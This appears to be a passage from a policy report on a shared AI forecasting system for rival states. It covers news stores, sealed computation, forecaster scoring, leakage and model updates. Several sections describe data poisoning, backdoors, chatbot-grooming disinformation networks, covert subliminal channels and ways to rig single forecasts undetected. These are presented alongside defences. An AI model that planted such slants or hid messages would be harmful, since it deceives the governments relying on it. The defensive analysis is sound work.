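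AI models could help with the fifth step by inventing awkward incidents. Forethought imagines AI adjudicators that suggest clearer terms before a dispute arises, but says current systems lack a way to handle conflicting digital evidence about real-world events. People should therefore make the final decision, for example one judge from each state and a third whom both states accept before the year begins.

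### A dated store of news that both sides can search

The open web is a poor source for a forecast that others must check later. Pages change, search engines rank them by secret rules, and either government can publish whatever it wants the model to find. States A and B could instead build a shared store of news. Every hour, each state's computers would download new articles from an agreed list of outlets, and the two states would compare the texts. They would stamp each article with the time of capture, add its hash to a tree like the one for the training documents, and publish the tree's root. The forecasting system would search only this store.

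Each forecast record would contain the root, the search queries and every article the search returned. State B could then repeat the forecast months later with exactly the news available at the time, and nobody could slip in a backdated article. Both sides must also use the same search program. If the store has 4,000 articles about a strait and the model reads 20, the ranking rule largely determines what information it gets.

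Storage costs little, because 200,000 articles a day at about 5 kilobytes each take up only one gigabyte. Delay is a bigger drawback, since a store updated hourly could miss the latest developments in a fast-moving crisis.

The store also makes it easy to test how much a forecast depends on one government's press. The engineers rerun the question with some of the articles removed and leave everything else unchanged. The results for the boarding question might be:

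| Articles the system could search | Average of 50 runs |
|---|---|
| The whole store | 8% |
| Without State A's outlets | 14% |
| Without State B's outlets | 7% |
| Without either | 12% |

State A's outlets lower the forecast by 6 points, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 2. The engineers can remove State A's articles in smaller and smaller batches until they find the ones responsible. These might be accurate reports that the navy has called its ships home, or a series of opinion pieces about State A's peaceful intentions. The test doesn't distinguish between the two, so the engineers would have to read the articles. All 200 runs would take less than an hour on one chip and cost under two dollars.

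Removing outlets may not be enough. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a trial by the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk. An AI model answered questions about Russian claims with and without a blocklist of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and only 1 with it. The model still agreed with the claims about as often either way, in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other. These numbers are too small to show a difference, but the same claim may well have reached the model through sites that were not on the list. Engineers should therefore trace each claim to its first appearance and remove everything that copies it.

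### What networks of false news sites have achieved

The Pravda network, run from Moscow, is the best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web. It had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers.

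Later work found a much smaller effect. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test in April 2025 that put 13 questions to four chatbots several times, from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only 4 of them used it to support the falsehood. The paper criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. The paper's own test was small and used only English.

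The chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only in response to narrow questions about details that no reputable outlet had covered. Researchers call such a gap a data void. The chatbots may have cited the network simply because they found little else.

A far larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), supports the view that this network has had little reach. It examined 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about the 2026 Latvian election. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the citations of sources that hostile states own or influence. Most of the other citations were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Answers in Russian cited hostile-state sources in 34.6 per cent of cases, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely mentioned that a source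 belonged to a state.

Data voids are more dangerous. GDI built its questions from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore, and two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of their answers. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral Large's eight answers to it ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

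The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a single Russian propaganda outfit and got a result between these extremes. About one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims and 52 per cent rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the study. Demos also warned of false stories planted on sites that look reputable, which a list of known propaganda sites would miss.

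These studies tested different models on different questions, so their percentages do not form a trend. They do suggest that flooding the web has little effect on subjects that many good reporters cover. But a clash between two ships is a data void for its first few hours, when the only sources may be the two navies and the websites that copy them. A forecast made then could start from a false account of the clash.

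Several rules would reduce this risk. The search program could treat all articles based on one statement as a single source, so that 150 copies carry no more weight than one. The store could label state-owned outlets and exclude websites less than a year old. If the system finds no independent account, it could publish two forecasts, one for each navy's version. Engineers should also check the record of everything the model read, because GDI found that Claude sometimes used web searches that produced no citations.

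### Leaving secrets out, or adjusting for them privately

Forecasts based only on public sources will miss some of the most important events. Fortune (2026) reports that before the raid that captured Maduro, the odds on Polymarket of his capture by the end of January were as low as 5.5 per cent. That may have been reasonable given the public evidence, but anyone who had seen the order for the raid would have given a far higher figure. Fortune also reports that one newly created account made more than $400,000 on the capture, and that prosecutors charged a US soldier over the bets in April.

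Secret intelligence helps forecasters less when a leader is still deciding than when a government has already given an order. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) concludes that individuals' intentions are hard to deduce even with high-quality classified intelligence. Leaving secrets out therefore does little harm to forecasts made before a decision, and it lets both states examine all the evidence and repeat every run.

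Each government could also start from the public forecast and adjust it privately. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = public odds × *L*,

where *L* is how many times likelier the secret evidence would be if the event were coming than if it were not. Suppose the public forecast of a boarding is 8 per cent, which is odds of 0.087. State B then intercepts a message that it considers five times likelier if State A is planning a boarding. The odds rise to 0.43 and the probability to 30 per cent.

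With this method, the states no longer share a single forecast. State B prepares for a 30 per cent risk while State A sees only the published 8 per cent, and State A cannot check whether State B misread the message. But because both accept the same starting point, they know that the disagreement comes from the secret evidence or the weight State B gave it. State B's analysts must also avoid counting evidence twice. If an official has already described the message to a newspaper, the article is in the store and has affected the 8 per cent.

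### Sealed computation and what its answers reveal

In the third arrangement, both governments would enter their secrets into a secure enclave or the jointly guarded room, and only a probability would come out. The two states would share a forecast that used everything they knew, but nobody could read all the evidence behind it. When a chatbot's false report nearly sent US forces aboard a Chinese ship, officials stopped the operation because they could check the underlying intelligence. They could not have found the mistake if the report had come from a sealed computation.

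The forecast can also reveal the secret. Suppose the public forecast is 8 per cent, State B has entered nothing, and the sealed forecast is 30 per cent. State B can divide the sealed odds by the public odds and learn that State A holds evidence with an *L* of about 5. It can then ask narrower questions to find out what that evidence is. If State A has ordered a boarding near one of 16 ports, State B can ask about eight of them together and see whether the probability jumps. It then halves the group that contains the port and asks again. Four questions identify the port, and ten would be enough for 1,000 ports.

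Betting markets may already leak secrets in a similar way. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) reports a major spike in bets on war an hour before the American strikes began. Anyone watching Polymarket could have taken the spike as a warning, whether or not the bettors knew about the plan.

The states could add random error to each answer, but State B could average it away. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging the answers to 100 slightly different versions of a question reduces that to 1 point. Rounding the answers and limiting the number of questions work better, but they make the system less useful in a crisis, when both governments want frequent and precise updates.

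A more basic problem is that sealing an input does not show that it is true, even if nothing leaks. State A could enter a forged order telling its navy to stay away from State B's ships. If the model assigned such an order five times the probability when no boarding was coming as when one was, the forecast would fall from 8 per cent to less than 2. The enclave would still correctly certify that the approved model had processed the evidence as it should. Allen and colleagues make the same point with the example of the New York weather report.

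State A would have a strong motive to try this. Forethought notes that neutral mediators face a related problem, because mathematical theorems imply that a party will sometimes gain by misrepresenting its position unless the parties give up many good deals. The states could store a hash of each secret input and reveal the inputs after ten years, but the threat of such late exposure would hardly deter a government that expected to win a confrontation this month. They could also accept only secrets that make the state supplying them look more dangerous, but State A could then enter forged war plans to frighten State B into a concession.

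### Simmons's signed sensors

Cold War engineers solved part of this problem for seismometers, which record tremors. To check a ban on nuclear tests, one country (the monitor) would place seismometers on the territory of another (the host). The monitor feared that the host would replace the record of an explosion with that of a quiet day, while the host feared that the instruments would send out other information too. The host could alter the data if they were unprotected, but if the monitor encrypted them, the host could not see what was leaving its territory.

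Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, developed a way to satisfy both. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), he explains how it works with a pair of mathematical keys, one secret and one public.

1. The sensor adds an agreed pattern to each reading, such as 16 zeros after a reading of 48 binary digits. It then scrambles the whole message with a secret key that the host does not have.
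2. The host unscrambles the message with the public key before it leaves the country. It can see that the message contains the reading, the zeros and nothing else.
3. The monitor unscrambles the message too and looks for the zeros. Without the secret key, the host can only guess at a forgery, and a guess has one chance in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, of producing them.

This is a form of digital signature that lets everybody read the data but lets only holders of the secret key change them. A monitor with the key, however, could forge the record of an explosion and accuse the host. In 1988, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* described a remedy that chains together signatures from two or more parties. Each party needs to trust only the part it supplied, and nobody can forge a record undetected unless all of them collude. A 1996 Sandia paper, *Authentication of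 data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures for the network that now sends data to the test-ban data centre in Vienna.

Simmons also discovered that a signature can carry a hidden message. A dishonest designer could make two different scrambled messages produce the same reading, then have the sensor send one to signal 0 and the other to signal 1 without the host noticing. In some signature methods, the hidden message can be as long as the open one. ScienceBlogs (2018) links the discovery to arms control around the 1979 SALT 2 agreement, when the United States was to have 100 Minuteman missiles and up to 1,000 launch sites. Ten hidden binary digits would be enough to identify one of those sites.

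Someone could use the same trick to send secrets out of the guarded room. States A and B should therefore jointly generate any random numbers used in the signatures and round the published probabilities to whole percentages, since extra decimal places could also carry a message.

### Why an informant cannot sign the truth

In the 1988 paper on his method, Simmons assumes that a suitable system for collecting the data exists and that cheats can only tamper with the data it produces. Engineers can make this assumption fairly safe for a seismometer by inspecting it, sealing it in a borehole, testing it against known earthquakes and comparing its readings with those of distant stations.

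Digital signatures can prove that nobody altered an intelligence report, but not that what the human source said is true. An informant may lie, repeat a rumour or work for the other side. Before the Iraq war of 2003, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his account in its case for war. He later admitted that he had made it up, which signatures on the reports sent from Germany to Washington would not have revealed.

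Rivals also cannot check an informant as they would check an instrument. If State A has a spy in State B's defence ministry, it will not let State B interview him, because State B would arrest him. Intercepted messages and satellite pictures come from machines, but usually one state built those machines and operates them alone. If State A digitally signs a picture with its own key, State B learns only that State A vouches for the picture.

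States A and B would therefore do best to keep most secrets out of the shared forecast and let each government adjust it privately. A government that badly wants the forecast to reflect a secret could declassify it and add it to the store, where the other government can dispute it. Sealed inputs make more sense for instruments that both states have inspected. For example, a position recorder on each of State A's patrol ships could send signed and encrypted readings to the guarded room. The forecast could then take the ships' movements into account without revealing the patrol routes to State B, provided that State B could not ask enough questions to work them out.

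## Measuring whether the forecasts are good enough

Fair questions, a shared store of news and an honest model can still produce poor forecasts. On ordinary questions, States A and B can measure their system's accuracy by comparing its forecasts with what happens. They cannot do this for the questions that worry them most, such as whether a war will break out, because such events are too rare.

### Scoring five questions

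Suppose two systems each answer five questions in January, and by December only the ceasefire question has turned out "yes".

| Question | Outcome | System 1 | Squared gap | System 2 | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will State A's navy board a ship? | No | 20% | 0.040 | 8% | 0.006 |
| Will the ceasefire hold? | Yes | 20% | 0.640 | 70% | 0.090 |
| Will the port close? | No | 20% | 0.040 | 10% | 0.010 |
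| Will State B impose sanctions? | No | 20% | 0.040 | 30% | 0.090 |
| Will either state recall its ambassador? | No | 20% | 0.040 | 5% | 0.003 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.16 | | 0.04 |

For comparison, a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

System 1 is perfectly calibrated on these questions, since it gave five events a 20 per cent chance each and one of them happened. But its forecasts don't help the states tell likely events from unlikely ones. System 2 is only slightly less well calibrated, since its forecasts add up to 1.23 expected events when one happened, and its Brier score is a quarter of System 1's (lower is better). Five questions are far too few to judge either system, but the example shows why the states need to check both calibration and the Brier score.

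Brier scores are comparable only between systems that answered the same questions, because easy questions produce good scores. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that rankings can also reward gambling. If many questions depend on one election, a system that bets everything on one candidate has an even chance of an excellent score, so it is more likely to top the ranking than a system that gives honest probabilities. States A and B should therefore not pick a system just because it won a contest whose questions were closely linked.

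### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions that a program generates from statistics such as share prices, and half are "market" questions from betting markets and forecasting websites.

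In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In a preliminary ranking based only on dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of them. Such early leads can disappear. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that three of four Google DeepMind models had fallen back below the superforecasters as more results came in.

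This comparison relies on little human data. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have known outcomes. The AI systems answered different questions, up to 3,076 per system, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

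Participants also see a recent market price for each market question, so an AI system can do well by copying it. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it significantly. On the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and 50 is Epoch AI's "uninformed guess", Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6 on market questions in August. Copying the price would have scored about 71. The institute's own simple models, which lack the tools of the best entries, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

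This matters to States A and B because many of their questions will have no market, and a government could push the price in a small market either way. Good search may replace the price. On ForecastBench's market questions, Alur and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.085 with search and no prices, better than the market's 0.096. Adding the prices improved the score to 0.075. However, these were past events, which are a less reliable test.

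The forecasting website Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time and cannot see each other's forecasts. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions, of which 63 were yes-or-no, 27 asked for a number and 9 were multiple choice. The score for a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes" is

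100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

Metaculus reports that the bots' average score against the professionals was −1.25, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A bot would get about that score by giving a 49.4 per cent chance to an event that the professionals gave 50 per cent and that then happened. A year earlier the bots averaged −20, equivalent to giving the same event 41 per cent.

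Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that the gap shrank to −0.26 in the summer round, far too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. Combining more bots did not help; a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The AIA Forecaster, Bridgewater's system, reached similar accuracy earlier, but on past events. Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.1076 on 498 ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.1110 for superforecasters, a difference that was not statistically significant. On harder questions about politics, economics and technology, the system was less accurate than the market price, scoring 0.1258 to the market's 0.1106. The 1,610 forecasts in that test covered only 322 events, each at five dates, so the effective sample was smaller than 1,610. An average of the system's forecasts and the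 market's was more accurate than either alone.

### Claims that AI has passed the best humans

Some of the boldest claims in 2026 came from people who sell AI forecasts. Dan Schwarz, chief executive of FutureSearch, said in an interview published by The Transcript Desk as *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had reached a superhuman level. But after describing the evidence from ForecastBench, Metaculus and betting markets, he conceded that "none of these three methods is very credible on its own". Lightning Rod, another seller, announced parity with the superforecasters in July, when they still ranked first overall with 69.3 index points to its own model's 67.7. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Those standings were provisional, and de Neufville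 works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

The sceptics have interests too, since Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally work in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. It also complains that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices.

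Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. There is good support for the claim that AI equals them on questions that come due within a few months. The Metaculus results do not support the claim that AI beats them, and the case that AI can outperform a busy market is weaker still.

These results describe the best systems, most of which use leading commercial models. The model that States A and B train from scratch would be at least a year behind. It might forecast about as well as the bots of mid-2025, which clearly lost to the professionals. That could still be useful, but the states should test the model on their own questions, because a good score on football and share prices is weak evidence of how well it would forecast a dispute over a strait. They should compare its forecasts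 with those of their own analysts and with a simple rule, such as quoting the past frequency of similar events.

### Why tests on past events mislead

The quickest way to test a system is to ask it about past events while hiding everything published after a chosen date. Schwarz says FutureSearch can evaluate a new model this way within 24 hours. Testing the model on future events means waiting months for the outcomes, and by then a newer model may have replaced it.

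But the choice of questions can leak the answers, as the training data can. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a system is tested in 2025 and has the test date, it can infer that the answer is no, because the testers already know the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one well-known collection and at least 10 per cent in another. Questions written from news reports after the events are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set, even weak programs were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

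Search can also leak answers, either through old pages that websites have since updated or through rankings that reflect what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, they got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. The two states' dated store of news would keep out pages updated later, but to avoid leaks through rankings, they would also have to use an old search program or a simple one that only counts matching words.

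Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65 per cent of their search results revealed something from after the forecast date. Each forecast draws on many results, so the share of forecasts affected could be much larger. If each forecast used 20 results, and leaks were spread at random, about 28 per cent of forecasts would include at least one. Their system beat the superforecasters by only 0.0034, which a system could gain by learning the answers to about 3 per cent of typical questions. Most leaks reveal less than the full answer, and in a small test on live markets the system did about as well as the market, but leaks could still account for such a narrow lead over the superforecasters.

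Telling a model to ignore what it learned about events after the forecast date does not reliably keep that information out of its forecasts. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) finds substantial leakage with ordinary prompts and with unfiltered search, and argues that models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

A partial leak can do almost as much damage as a complete one. Suppose an honest system would have given the boarding an 8 per cent chance, and the boarding happened. The squared gap is 0.92², or 0.85. If a half-remembered report moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 54 per cent, the squared gap falls to 0.46², or 0.21. Half the leaked information has produced three-quarters of the possible improvement, a general result that Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive for leaks that pull a forecast towards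 the truth. (Stadie also worked on the Bridgewater system.)

Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for leaks is unreliable. Testers compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and treat better scores on the earlier events as a sign of leakage. But a model can do better on those events without any leakage, because it legitimately knows more about the period just before the cutoff and its knowledge becomes outdated afterwards. Four of five leading models failed a check of this kind on questions whose outcomes they could not have seen. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can never separate leakage from skill and up-to-date knowledge.

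A sudden drop in accuracy at the freeze date, when the training data end, points to leakage, because memorised outcomes stop there while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. States A and B know their freeze date exactly, so they can run this test more easily than outsiders studying a commercial model. The date must also apply to the human ratings and examples used late in training, since these can carry newer information. But the test measures leakage only near the freeze date, and late reporting of events can hide it.

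### Sealing forecasts in advance

Questions about future events avoid these leaks, but the two states must also make sure nobody changes the forecasts afterwards, which they can do with hashes.

1. For each question, they write down the agreed wording, the probability, the time of the forecast and a long random number.
2. They hash each record, combine the 1,000 hashes into a tree like the one for the training documents, and publish its root.
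3. After the outcomes are known, they publish all 1,000 records. Anyone can recompute the root and the Brier score.

Without the random number, an outsider could work out a sealed forecast by hashing the record with each of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched. If State A sealed each forecast separately, it could seal one of 10 per cent and another of 90 for the same question, then reveal only the better one. A single root for an agreed list of questions prevents this, because State A must then reveal exactly one forecast for each. A missing record should count as the worst possible score.

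States A and B both run the shared system, so each already knows its forecasts. The seal protects the record against later edits and lets other governments check it. The seal also lets each state enter its private system in the same contest without revealing that system's forecasts to the other state, which might copy them.

Sealing does not stop forecasts from affecting events. If the system gives a boarding an 80 per cent chance, State B may reroute its ships, which prevents the boarding and makes a good forecast score badly. The states should therefore report scores on questions about their own conduct separately.

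A year of sealed forecasts would allow fairly precise comparisons. On the 57 market questions with human forecasts, the 95 per cent margin of error for the gap between the superforecasters' and the market's Brier scores was about 0.017. If the gap varied as much across the states' questions, 1,000 of them would reduce the margin to about 0.004. That is precise enough to detect a system clearly worse than the states' analysts, at least on common events.

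### Dangers too rare to score

Suppose the system gives each of many dangers a 1 per cent chance, but the true rate is 3 per cent. A government relying on it would prepare for a third of the real risk. To find this out, testers count how many of the events happen and ask whether there are too many for 1 per cent to be right. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of catching the error. The usual approximation gives the number of questions they need:

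*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 240.

An exact calculation gives about 260 questions. With that many, the testers would expect 2.6 events if the forecasts were right and 7.8 if the true rate were 3 per cent. They would raise the alarm if six or more occurred.

The questions must also be independent. Twelve monthly questions about one crisis count as fewer than twelve tests, because one leader's decision could settle them all. For a war between States A and B, testing the forecasts with one fairly independent question a year would take 240 years. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, and it might leave nobody to score the forecasts. A different scoring rule would not make up for the shortage of events.

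Years without a war provide very little evidence either way. A quiet year is 98 per cent (0.97/0.99) as likely under a 3 per cent annual risk as under a 1 per cent risk, and ten quiet years in a row are still about 82 per cent as likely. A government that initially thought the two rates equally plausible would still put a 45 per cent chance on the higher one after those ten years.

### What to measure instead

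The states could score forecasts of early-warning indicators, which are frequent events that tend to come before the danger. For a naval war, these might include warning shots, unannounced exercises and recalled ambassadors. With 20 such questions a month, the system would have a record on 240 of them after a year. The states could then measure how well it forecasts day-to-day tensions, but the system could forecast warning shots perfectly and still be wrong about how often they lead to war. A state could also stage or suppress some indicators once it knew its rival was watching them.

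Indicators may work less well for dangers from AI itself. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. One miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happen, and some experts deny that there is a general problem. But repeated errors in the same direction would mean that a good record on ordinary politics does not carry over to AI. Schwarz recalls that one of the best forecasters he has worked with expected to lose to FutureSearch's system on near-term questions but to have "a huge edge" in a world that AI had transformed.

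The states could use conditional questions to examine the links between events, for example by asking whether anyone will fire if a boarding takes place. Testers can score the answer only if a boarding happens, so they would have to discard most of these questions or use incidents between other navies. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before his November 2026 article and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he consulted thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters.

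A correct answer to a conditional question can also lead to a bad decision. War may well be more likely in years when State A doubles its patrols, but State A may double them because tension is already high. The forecast does not show whether the patrols raise the risk. Alexander describes an experiment that the institute is running with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect, then compare it with an AI's forecast. Governments cannot replay a crisis, but the experiment could show how much less accurate AI systems are on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

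The states can also break a risk into steps and check each one. Suppose the system estimates the chance of a war that begins with an incident at sea. The last column of the table shows how many cases testers would need, using the same kind of test as before, to detect that the true probability was 30 per cent higher than stated.

| Step | Stated probability | If 30% higher | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
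| A serious incident happens this year | 50% | 65% | About 70 |
| Someone is killed, given an incident | 20% | 26% | About 290 |
| The other side retaliates, given a death | 40% | 52% | About 100 |
| War follows, given retaliation | 25% | 32.5% | About 220 |
| All four steps | 1% | 2.9% | |

Records from other navies could supply many cases for the early steps. But there have not been 220 comparable cases of retaliation between two modern rivals, so the last step would remain largely a matter of judgement. The table also shows how modest errors multiply. If the estimate for every step is 30 per cent too low, the final figure is too low by a factor of almost three. The chain covers only wars that start at sea, so the states would need other chains for wars that start in other ways.

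Breaking the risk down still helps, because the two governments can see where they disagree. State B might accept the first three numbers and dispute only the fourth, so experts from both sides could focus their debate on that number.

### Rigging one forecast in a thousand

A small tilt on 20 of the year's 1,000 questions would barely change the average score, and a large one on a single question is even harder to notice. Suppose an honest system would give a boarding a 28 per cent chance, and State A gets the published figure down to 8 per cent. A shift of 20 points raises the expected squared gap for that question by 0.20², or 0.04. Spread over 1,000 questions, the average Brier score gets worse by

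0.04 / 1,000 = 0.00004.

The margin of error for a year's scores was about 0.004, a hundred times as large as the change, so no test of the average score would detect it.

The outcome may even make the rigged forecast look better than the honest one. If no boarding takes place, which has a 72 per cent chance, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.006 for the rigged forecast of 8 per cent and 0.078 for the honest forecast of 28 per cent. If the boarding does take place, State A can point out that events with an 8 per cent chance sometimes happen.

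One reply is that State A must know in advance which question will matter. The states freeze the model months before they write the questions, so a saboteur who plants documents before the freeze cannot know which ship, port or month will later be at the centre of a crisis. State A could instead lower every forecast about its navy, but that would leave more evidence. If it moved them all from 28 to 8 per cent, testers who scored that group separately would need only about two dozen independent outcomes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the slant. Name-swap tests could reveal it sooner, because they don't require any outcomes.

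This is a good argument against a saboteur who has to guess which forecasts will matter, such as a third country or a lone engineer, but it is much weaker against a government planning the event itself. If State A intends to board a ship in March, it knows months ahead which forecast it wants to keep low, just as the officials who planned the raid on Caracas knew which questions about Venezuela mattered. If State A puts a backdoor in the model, it may not even need to know the forecast at the time, because it can choose later which one to trigger.

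A rerun would expose any change State A made to the prompt or the articles after the crisis began, but not a backdoor. Before relying on one of the few forecasts that could lead to military action, State B should therefore also reword the question, remove State A's statements from the search results, and compare the answer with that of its own private model.

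## Keeping the system going through updates, disputes and bad relations

Every check so far applies to a single version of the system. The model is not updated after its freeze date, so its background knowledge goes out of date even though the news store supplies reports of later events. After two years, its forecasts might still rely on outdated information, such as the name of a retired admiral as commander of State A's navy. States A and B will therefore have to replace the model from time to time, and each replacement will be a new model that nobody has tested.

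### What each update reopens

The data are the easiest part to recheck. If the states add 300 million documents from the past year to their 5 billion, the inspectors only have to screen the new ones, because the hash tree shows that the old ones have not changed.

The states could save money by training last year's model further on only the new documents. These contain 6 per cent as much text as the original collection, so the chips would cost about $90,000 instead of $1.5 million. But if inspectors had since removed planted documents from the original collection, further training might not erase what the model had learned from them. The new documents would also come last in training, when planted text has the most lasting effect. Training from scratch on the whole updated collection in a random order avoids both problems.

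After an update, both sides' testers must redo all the tests for hidden slants, because a small change in training can alter many individual answers. They also need new scenarios, since each state has now seen the other's old ones.

The states could update the system once a year or much more often, as AI companies do. In a yearly update, they might freeze the data on 1 January, train the new version for a month, test it for three months, run it alongside the old one for two, and switch over on 1 July. The table compares this schedule with monthly updates, each with one month of training and one of testing.

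| | One version a year | A new version every month |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the model's knowledge while in use | 6 to 18 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Time to test each version | 3 months | 1 month |
| Yearly training cost for each state | $1.5 million | $18 million |
| Forecasts on which to score each version | 1,000 | About 83 |
| Margin of error when comparing its Brier score with the analysts' | 0.004 | 0.014 |

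Monthly versions would also give a saboteur twelve chances a year instead of one. A model that learned from each day's news would be even harder to check, because the file both states had approved would be replaced within a day. Yearly versions are the better choice, since the news store already supplies most of the recent information a forecast needs.

Running the old and new versions side by side on the same evidence shows the states how much the update alone changes a forecast. If the old version gives an 8 per cent chance of a boarding and the new one gives 12 per cent, the states can announce before the switch that the 4-point rise does not mean tensions have grown.

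Some repairs, such as fixing a security hole in the search program, cannot wait until July. The states could allow a repair at once if rerunning the last three months' forecasts, at a cost of about $10, reproduced them bit for bit. Any repair that changed a forecast would need both states' approval.

The two governments should fix the date of each update in advance, so that neither can demand a new model just because it dislikes a forecast. If they cannot agree on the new version, the old one could stay in use for one more year, with its age printed beside every forecast. Without the one-year limit, a government that the old version favoured could block every successor.

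### When two reruns disagree

Suppose State A's machines put the chance of the boarding at 8 per cent and State B's put it at 11 per cent, although the two figures should match to the last digit. The engineers could look for the cause in this order.

1. Compare hashes. Each side hashes its weights, programs, prompt, question and rule for combining runs. If State B's prompt has a different hash, it may have kept last month's version. This check takes minutes.
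2. Compare inputs. The engineers check the root of the news store, the list of retrieved articles and their order, the random seed and the batch size. State B's copy of the store may have missed an hourly update.
3. Compare chips. They find the first token at which the two texts differ and compute that one step again on both kinds of chip. A near tie between the two leading candidates points to rounding, and a wide gap points to a fault or tampering.
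4. Publish both figures. If the engineers have not found the cause by an agreed deadline, the states publish 8 and 11 per cent together, with a note on which checks the two runs passed.

The deadline might be two days in normal times and one hour in a crisis. The engineers can keep looking for the cause after publication.

A state could abuse this procedure by altering its own copy to cast doubt on a forecast it disliked. To guard against that, the states could let a neutral laboratory hold the weights and recorded inputs, rerun the forecast, and report which of the two figures it obtained.

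### Who decides

Engineers can find a wrong file, but governments must decide how many unexplained mismatches to tolerate. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Those numbers were based on how much doubt each government would accept, not on seismologists' advice, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. States A and B should therefore agree on how many unexplained mismatches they will tolerate before any forecast is in dispute.

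In 2000, the United States and Russia worked out detailed decision rules for a joint centre that would share warnings of missile launches. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), the centre would have two heads with equal rights, one from each country. A Joint Commission would meet at least twice a year and decide by agreement, and its decisions would bind both heads. Any issue it could not settle within 30 days would go to the two governments.

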